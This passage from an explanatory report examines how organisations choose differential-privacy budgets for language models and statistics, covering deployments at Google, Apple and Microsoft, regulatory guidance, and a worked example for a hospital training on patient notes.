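On these figures, the noise caused no loss in quality that users would notice. But the private models were also newer, and pretraining on web text may have hidden some of the loss. Next-word prediction also depends mostly on phrases common to millions of phones. The noise removes facts that appear in only one person's messages, which a next-word model doesn't need.

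The published ε values omit some of the privacy loss. Xu and colleagues did not count the loss from using the data to tune the settings. Each figure also covers only one model, but a phone can contribute to several. In Germany, the next-word model has an ε of 6.4 and the ranking model 9.0, so a phone that helped train both has a combined ε of about 11.5.

### Training on encrypted uploads

In September 2026 Google published a replacement for this system. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe it in detail, and a Google Research announcement under the same title followed on 2 October. It works like this:

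1. The phone checks a public log that names every program allowed to process its data.
2. It encrypts the training text itself, not a model update, and uploads it once.
3. A key service releases the decryption key only to the listed programs, which run in trusted execution environments, areas of a chip that the server's operator cannot read.
4. The program trains the model there, adds the noise and releases only the private result.

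By the usual definition this is no longer federated learning, because the text leaves the phone. Google adopted a broader definition in 2024, based on whether people keep control of who can use their data and how. Outsiders can now read the code that adds the noise, but users have to trust the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current chips of this kind have known weaknesses.

With all the uploads available, the program can also plan which phones contribute to each round. A run of 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each needs 32.5 million contributions, so with 11.8 million uploads no phone has to contribute more than three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. For the same guarantee (ρ = 0.232), σ could therefore fall from 9.54 to 5.16.

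Google tested an English model from the new system against its production model, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected did not differ measurably. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Google describes the fall in ρ from 0.641 to 0.215 as a budget three times smaller, but ε fell from about 7.5 to 4.1. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker could detect at most about 5% of the phones, down from about 12%.

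Both models in this test were private, so the test did not measure accuracy without noise. The largest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

For some purposes an organisation may not need to train a model. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system for studying how people use the company's AI features. A language model on protected hardware sorts each transcript by topic, and analysts see only noisy counts. USENIX conference slides give an ε of 1 per user for the step that discovers the topics. A hospital that wants to know what its letters are about could do the same, with a much smaller privacy budget than it would need to train a model to write them.

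### Daily allowances at Apple and Microsoft

Apple's phones add noise to data before sending it, so users don't have to trust Apple with the raw data. In 2017 Apple documented budgets of ε between 2 and 8, depending on the feature, but these covered a single event, such as one newly typed word. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) also lists the daily limits. The feature that learns new words for the keyboard had ε = 8 and could send two reports a day, so the daily total was 16, which raises the factor e^ε from about 3,000 to almost 9 million.

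The privacy budget also resets each day, so by simple addition a month of daily use gives ε = 480. The keyboard is only one of several features. Their daily limits, as listed in the blog post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* by the privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines, add up to ε = 54 per day for someone who reaches every limit.

The real leakage is probably smaller than these totals suggest. Apple's emoji feature uses ε = 4 and allows one report a day. Under the simple scheme that Cyffers analysed, a phone choosing among 3,790 emoji would report the right one only 1.4% of the time. Apple's algorithm is different, but the same reasoning applies. This reasoning is weaker at larger budgets, because the same scheme would report the right emoji 44% of the time at ε = 8. Apple also removes identifiers and mixes the reports, which Ted expects would give a better guarantee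 against anyone who sees only the combined counts.

Microsoft's policy caps total ε at 4 for each user's data over six months. According to Khavkin and Toch, the company used the whole allowance for a model that suggests replies to emails and chat messages. The same research team had mainly used ε = 3 and δ = 10^-10 in the earlier experiments, while the product had ε = 4 and δ = 10^-7. This is the published deployment most similar to a hospital's, because one organisation holds confidential messages and trains on them centrally.

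### How widely the budgets vary

Khavkin and Toch collected 42 deployments by companies, governments and charities, and compared them with 81 academic papers. The median ε was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and charities, and 0.1 for the papers. A quarter of the companies gave no reason for their choice. Among the deployments, ε ranged from 0.1, for a set of statistics on Wikipedia editors in Russia, to about 35, for US Census Bureau tables on businesses.

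Most of these systems publish counts rather than models, so the medians are a poor guide to budgets for fine-tuning. The academic median of 0.1 is also much lower than the budgets in language model experiments, which are mostly between 1 and 10.

Even ε values for similar systems are hard to compare. Ted compares a system with ε = 0.2 per user per day to one with ε = 3 per user per month. The first protects a single day better, but its ε adds up to 6 over 30 days, so the second protects the month better. ε also depends on the choice of δ. Ted converts everything to δ = 10^-5, which lowers the ε of Google's least private keyboard model from 13.7 to 10.6. Khavkin and Toch give the privacy unit for these models as one phone per 24 hours, apparently because of the timer, whereas Google's calculation covers everything a phone contributes to a model.

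Publishing the details lets outsiders find mistakes. Recurve, an energy company, reported ε = 0.843 for statistics from smart meters, which it calculated by multiplying a budget of 6.8 by the fraction of homes it sampled, 12.4%. That shortcut works only for small budgets, and Ted's corrected figure is 4.72.

### What companies do not publish

A team at Oblivious, a privacy start-up, began work on a public registry of differential privacy deployments in 2024, and it launched in September 2025. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a more detailed prototype, filled it with 21 deployments and showed it to 16 people who work with differential privacy. Most of the entries came from technology companies, and few involved machine learning. Most lacked any measure of accuracy, so some participants tried to guess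 it from the number of people in the data. Under OpenDP's *Transparency Tiers*, the rules for the public registry, an entry at the lowest level doesn't have to state ε.

The participants suggested that companies leave these gaps because publishing their settings invites criticism and perhaps attention from regulators, and reveals that they use sensitive data. One participant suspected that companies keep quiet about private machine learning because they are less sure that the protection works.

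The most obvious gap in the published cases is failures. A company that tried private training and gave up has no product to describe, so the published cases overstate how often it works. As a small exception, Xu and colleagues report that one method for setting the clipping limit automatically failed on the German keyboard model, which learned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds. Comparisons with a non-private model are almost as rare. Google's live tests are the best available, but Google has millions of phones to draw on.

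Neither Ted's list nor Khavkin and Toch's survey includes a language model trained on clinical notes or legal documents. Khavkin and Toch found that healthcare has adopted differential privacy more slowly than other fields, partly because of legal requirements. The health-related entries are counts and tables, such as search trends during the pandemic, the types of health data that iPhone users track, and a synthetic version of Israel's birth register. Hospitals may be training private models without disclosing it, but a hospital choosing a budget for a model trained on its discharge letters has no published deployment to follow.

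## Guidance and user studies: how people choose a privacy budget

A hospital with no published deployment to follow can turn to official and expert advice. Much of this advice consists of lists of budgets that others have used, according to *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026). Copying a budget from such a list is risky, since a quarter of the companies in Khavkin and Toch's survey gave no reason for the one they chose.

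### What NIST and researchers recommend

Near and Darais (2023) call the choice of ε an open question in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft written for NIST. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version in March 2025. Gary Howarth, one of its authors, said in NIST's announcement that there is no simple way to balance privacy with usefulness and that organisations have to work it out each time. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the vendor Captain Compliance, the final version still treats the choice of ε as an open question and warns that values above about 10 may not protect people, especially those with unusual records.

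The table compares the ranges in the 2023 draft with those on NIST's blog and those Ponomareva and colleagues proposed for machine learning.

| Source | Strong protection | Middle range | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and Darais, draft | ε up to 1 | Unclear above 1 | "Large" values |
| NIST blog | ε below 5 | 5 to 20, robust in a variety of settings | Above 20, too little experience to tell |
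| Ponomareva and colleagues | ε up to 1 | Up to 10, reasonable | Above 10, weak or none |

A budget of 4 is therefore conservative according to NIST's blog but of unclear value according to its draft. Ponomareva and colleagues' ranges apply only to a guarantee for each person, or to datasets in which each person contributes one example. A hospital that calculates ε = 8 per note cannot call this reasonable on their scale if its patients have several notes each.

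Their limit of 10 is also not based on a calculation of harm. They describe it as an undocumented goal that many developers share, and as roughly the point at which complex models keep acceptable accuracy. They concede that it looks dubious as a privacy guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) uses the same ranges for synthetic data. It calls a guarantee above 10 vacuous on its own, but adds that budgets in the lower ranges are not yet practical for training large language models on text.

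Near and Darais emphasize the privacy unit more than ε. In their example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 lattes a coffee stand sells in a month. A guarantee for each purchase hides whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611, but an attacker might still be able to tell a heavy buyer from an occasional one. OpenDP points out that neither Near and Darais's draft nor ISO/IEC 20889, an international standard on de-identification, explains how to choose a budget.

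### What health regulators accept as anonymous

Privacy law does not specify an ε either. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators judge this case by case, considering the means reasonably likely to be used, as the GDPR requires. The board lists differential privacy among the relevant measures, along with tests against membership inference and extraction, but it does not say what budget or attack success rate would be low enough.

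The European Medicines Agency's guidance on publishing clinical trial reports suggests a maximum re-identification risk of 9%. This limit is for documents, not models. If a hospital applied it to a model, so that an attacker who starts with a 1% belief could reach no more than 9%, ε could be at most about 2.3.

In the US, HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify health data. Under the "safe harbor" rule, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates, and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. It can then train a model on the notes without adding noise, even if the model memorises them word for word. A filter that misses some names would not meet this rule. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. According to the health department's 2012 guidance, no single number defines "very small"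 for every case. An expert could use ε as evidence, but would still have to argue that it is small enough.

### Capping what an attacker may come to believe

Instead of looking for an acceptable ε, an organisation can decide what risk it will tolerate and calculate ε from that. Pathiraja and Reiter do this for an attacker who wants to know whether a participant has a disease. The organisation chooses a factor B, the most by which its release may multiply the attacker's odds. The odds between two values of a trait can change by up to e^(2ε), so

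ε = ½ · ln B.

If the odds may double, ε is 0.35. If they may rise fivefold, it is 0.80.

B can depend on the attacker's prior beliefs. In their example, the organisation allows only a doubling for an attacker who thinks participants are no more likely than others to have the disease, but a fivefold rise for one already convinced that participants are far more likely to have it, since the release would hardly change that attacker's opinion. The organisation does not know which attacker it will face, so it uses the smallest ε that any of them requires, 0.35.

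They apply this to a study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants, about half of whom have the disease, compared with 0.125% of the population. Anyone who learns that a person took part can raise their estimate of the probability that the person has Crohn's from 0.125% to about 50% before seeing any results. No ε limits this jump, because it comes from the published design of the study. The same problem arises when a hospital is known to have trained a model only on notes from its HIV clinic.

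### From a tolerated belief to an amount of noise

Suppose the hospital keeps at most four notes per patient, and its 50,000 notes come from 12,500 patients with four each. The insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that Mrs Alder's notes are in the training data. The hospital decides that seeing the model should raise this to no more than 25%.

A chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so the odds may triple. This gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1 per patient, the same as in the coin-flip survey. By the group privacy rule, the budget for each of a patient's four notes is a quarter of this, about 0.27. δ grows by a factor of 6.3 over four notes, so a δ of 10^-5 per patient requires a δ of about 1.6 × 10^-6 per note.

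This covers only whether her notes are in the data. If the insurer already knows they are and wants to learn her diagnosis, Pathiraja and Reiter's formula halves the budget for the same tripling of the odds, to 0.55 per patient and 0.14 per note.

The next table shows how different privacy limits would affect the hospital's training, which again takes 500 steps with batches of about 1,000 notes. The noise multiplier comes from the Gaussian shortcut, with δ = 10^-5 per patient. The last column gives the number of patients needed to match the signal-to-noise ratio that 12,500 patients allow at ε = 8.

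| Highest belief from a 10% start | ε per patient | Noise multiplier σ | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 6.2 | 71,000 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.4 | 38,000 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 1.9 | 21,000 |
| 99.7% | 8 | 1.3 | 12,500 |

A privacy budget of 8, which many experiments use, would let the insurer become almost certain. Meeting the limit the hospital wanted requires about five times as much noise.

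### Ways to narrow the gap

Better privacy accounting can lower ε without reducing accuracy. In Ponomareva and colleagues' run with a million records, a better accountant lowered ε after one pass through the data from 1.2 to 0.59. Both figures are proven bounds for the same training run. If each record were one patient, a 10% belief could rise to 27% at the higher ε, which exceeds the hospital's limit, but only to 17% at the lower one. Counting only what the finished model reveals could lower ε further, but the existing proofs require a bowl-shaped error function, and language models are not trained with one.

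More patients also help. With about 71,000 patients, or six hospitals of this size, the model could be trained at ε = 1.1 with the same signal-to-noise ratio that one hospital has at ε = 8. This keeps δ at 10^-5, but a larger dataset needs a smaller δ, which raises the number of patients needed somewhat. The privacy guarantee is proven for any dataset size, but the hospital would have to measure any gain in accuracy, especially if the other hospitals' notes differ from its own.

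The cap on notes matters most when a few patients have very long files. If the hospital kept all forty notes from one patient, the group privacy rule would cut the budget per note from 0.27 to 0.027 for everyone. The cap avoids this, and its effect on ε is proven as long as the hospital picks each patient's notes without looking at anyone else's.

Patients with fewer notes get more protection than the cap guarantees. For someone with a single note, the budget of 0.27 limits the rise in belief to about 13%, and for someone with two notes the limit is 16%. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Ted recommends publishing such a breakdown. In his invented example, a model trained on hospital visits has an ε of 42 per person, which falls to 21 with better accounting. On closer analysis, each visit has ε = 7, and 75% of the people made only one visit.

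An audit cannot lower ε. Suppose the accountant gives ε = 8 per patient, but the best available attack reveals leakage equivalent to an ε of only 0.8. At that level of leakage, an insurer could raise its suspicion about a patient from 10% to 20% at most, which is within the hospital's limit. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that such a gap might justify an ε of up to 10 if outsiders can only query the model. But a stronger attack could later reveal more leakage.

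The hospital could instead promise a 25% limit that holds on average. This is less strict than the 25% limit above, which holds for every possible outcome of training, apart from the small probability that δ allows. Under the averaged bound that Kulynych and colleagues proved, an attacker whose guess is right 10% of the time without the model would be right at most 25% of the time with it. For Gaussian noise, this requires a μ of 0.61 per patient, or an ε of about 2.5, and σ falls from 6.2 to 3.0. The hospital should say which limit it is promising.

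### Pricing the harm

A belief of 25% may be harmless for some facts and ruinous for others. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, in *Differential Privacy* (2014), put a price on the harm. Let E be what a person expects to lose even without taking part: the cost of the bad event multiplied by its probability. Differential privacy limits the increase in any event's probability to a factor of e^ε, so taking part raises the expected loss by at most

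(e^ε − 1) · E.

If the organisation compensates N participants for their privacy risk, the total must fit its financial budget. It also needs enough participants and a large enough ε to get accurate results. Together, these conditions give a range of possible values for ε.

Hsu and colleagues give the example of a study with $30,000 for compensation that estimates the share of people with some property to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about 20,000 people at ε = 0.0083 and is affordable if E is below about $182. For smokers who fear a higher insurance premium, they assume a yearly loss of $1,274 and a 20% chance that the insurer finds out anyway. Multiplying the two gives an E of $255, which makes the study too expensive. For film ratings, a loss of $2,500 with a chance of one in 10,000 gives an E of only $0.25. A film-ratings study with 10,000 questions and $2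 million for compensation could use ε = 2.3 and pay 870,000 people about $2.20 each.

The same calculation shows that a hospital's privacy budget can be too large to limit a patient's expected loss. Suppose that a patient whose HIV status becomes known loses $50,000, and that the chance of this without the model is one in 1,000, so the expected loss E is $50. At ε = ln 3, the expected loss rises by at most $100 per patient, or $1.25 million for 12,500 patients. At ε = 8, the bound on the rise is $149,000 per patient, about three times the loss from disclosure.

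Hospitals do not usually pay patients for the use of their notes, but the figure could still help a board compare the model's risk with its benefit. The weak point is E, because the method assumes that people can estimate how likely the harm is without the study, and the result is proportional to that estimate. Hsu and colleagues add that deciding which harms a study is responsible for is partly a legal question.

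### Showing who is most exposed

Neither of these methods uses the data itself. Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, argue that people struggle to choose ε because it describes the worst case over all possible datasets, and not the people in the one they are responsible for. They calculate a risk indicator for each person. For a single number released with Laplace noise, it is

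|result with the person − result without the person| + Δ/ε,

where Δ is the most that any one person could change the result. Suppose a hospital publishes how many patients have a disease, and only one patient has it. Δ is 1. At ε = 1, the indicator is 2 for that patient and 1 for everyone else. At ε = 0.1 it is 11 and 10, so the patient hardly stands out. If the hospital requires the lowest indicator to be at least 80% of the highest, ε can be at most 0.25.

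An ε chosen this way depends on the private data, so publishing it leaks a little information about that data. Zhu and Castro Fernandez offer a second algorithm that adds noise to the choice and counts the extra privacy loss.

They tested the indicator in an online study. They recruited 100 people with degrees who studied computing or mathematics, gave them a short tutorial on differential privacy and kept the 56 who passed a quiz. Each participant chose an ε between 0.5 and 5 for two counts taken from census-style data. All 56 saw how accurate the answer would be at each setting, and 27 also saw the range of the risk indicators. Of those 27, 19 chose 1.5 or 2 for both counts. The other 29 participants' choices were much more scattered (p < 0.005). Participants who already knew about differential privacy chose no more consistently than the rest.

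The participants' consistency does not show that they chose well, however, since they may have agreed because the chart made the indicators look similar below 2. When Zhu and Castro Fernandez showed the same information as histograms to 20 other people, eight chose 3.5 or more for one of the counts. The indicator also measures risk relative to other people in the data, so it could look fine when everyone is badly exposed. It is also hard to apply to fine-tuning, because finding each patient's effect on the result would mean retraining the model without that patient, which the hospital would have to do 12,500 times.

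### What people understand by ε

Even people with quantitative training find the privacy budget hard to interpret. *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018) reports that 11 of 20 participants in a test of PSI, a tool for releasing private statistics, voiced confusion about the idea of a "budget". Many could still use the tool, and the researchers concluded that fewer controls might work better than more explanation.

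Patients have less guidance. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reviews earlier studies of how to explain differential privacy. Stating the risk in numbers improved understanding, but people with weak numerical skills often still struggled. Metaphors also helped, but they misled some people. The paper proposes a standard privacy label, designed with experts, that would let people compare products without understanding the mathematics.

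Researchers disagree about whether the public should have a say in choosing the privacy budget, ε. According to *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), end users are unlikely to choose ε by understanding how the noise works, and will probably rely on experts and plain explanations of the consequences. *To share or not to share* (2023) studies how much risk laypeople would accept before giving sensitive text to a private language system. It converts ε into frequencies such as "3 in 100", which people find easier to judge than a privacy budget. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) argues that a public body's budget must reflect public opinion on both privacy and usefulness, and be revisited as opinion changes. It also says that medical records are likely to need a small ε.

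A hospital could combine these views by asking a panel of patients how far an insurer's suspicion may rise. Patients can judge whether a rise from 10% to 25% is acceptable, and the hospital's engineers can convert their answer to ε.

### Do large budgets protect anyone?

Cyffers argues that privacy risk is hard to estimate with any method, and that differential privacy makes this difficulty visible through the choice of ε. Removing names looks simpler but can fail, as when a researcher identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly anonymous release. Cyffers also compares ε with accuracy, which remains an accepted measure even though most people could not say what accuracy a medical test needs. On this view, anyone who offers a different protection should have to show that it works, instead of waiting for others to break it.

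Cyffers concludes that the privacy unit and the trust model, meaning who adds the noise and who sees the raw data, matter more than the exact value of ε. The worked case supports part of this, since the same training run has ε = 0.27 per note and 1.1 per patient, and a hospital could publish either. But the value still matters once the unit is fixed, because going from 1.1 to 8 per patient raises the highest possible belief from 25% to 99.7%. Cyffers would probably accept this, since the argument is that the order of magnitude matters, not small differences.

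Cyffers treats a high ε that remains after careful accounting as evidence that nobody has yet achieved private learning for that task. For some tasks, private learning may be impossible. A model meant to predict which individuals have a mental illness, for example, has to learn the information that privacy should protect. Drafting discharge letters is better suited to private learning, because the doctor supplies the patient's details and the model mainly needs to learn how to write them up.

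*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that the theory does not support any conclusion about real privacy when ε is large, and that the same ε can leave different datasets with very different risks. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with the second point, since their models memorised very different amounts at equal budgets. The framework paper also questions whether any ε above zero has a clear interpretation. That seems too strong, because the belief limits above are a clear interpretation, and they are informative at ε = 1.1, though they stop being informative somewhere between 4 and 8.

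Ted defends large budgets. Organisations that reject a large ε usually share the data anyway, often using older anonymisation methods that offer no guarantee. Private models have also resisted realistic attacks better than their ε would suggest. If an attack does succeed, the organisation can lower ε until the guarantee is strong enough, whereas a broken anonymisation scheme usually needs a new design. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment in which a budget of ε = 320 per example made extraction from a language model 15 times less successful.

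Much of this evidence comes from attempts to recover whole texts, which is far harder than choosing between two diagnoses. Ponomareva and colleagues note that attackers who know the rest of the data and need to answer only one yes-or-no question come close to the theoretical limit, so a small ε is necessary against them. They also cite findings that ordinary techniques against overfitting, such as dropout, can protect against membership inference about as well as a very large ε. The case for a large budget is therefore stronger for phone numbers and long passages than for diagnoses.

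Ted's argument also depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If it would release the model without noise, ε = 8 per patient is an improvement. But it could also keep the model on its own machines and limit its use to staff who already have access to the notes. Compared with that, releasing the model at ε = 8 adds a risk for patients, and the hospital has to justify it by what outsiders would gain from the model.
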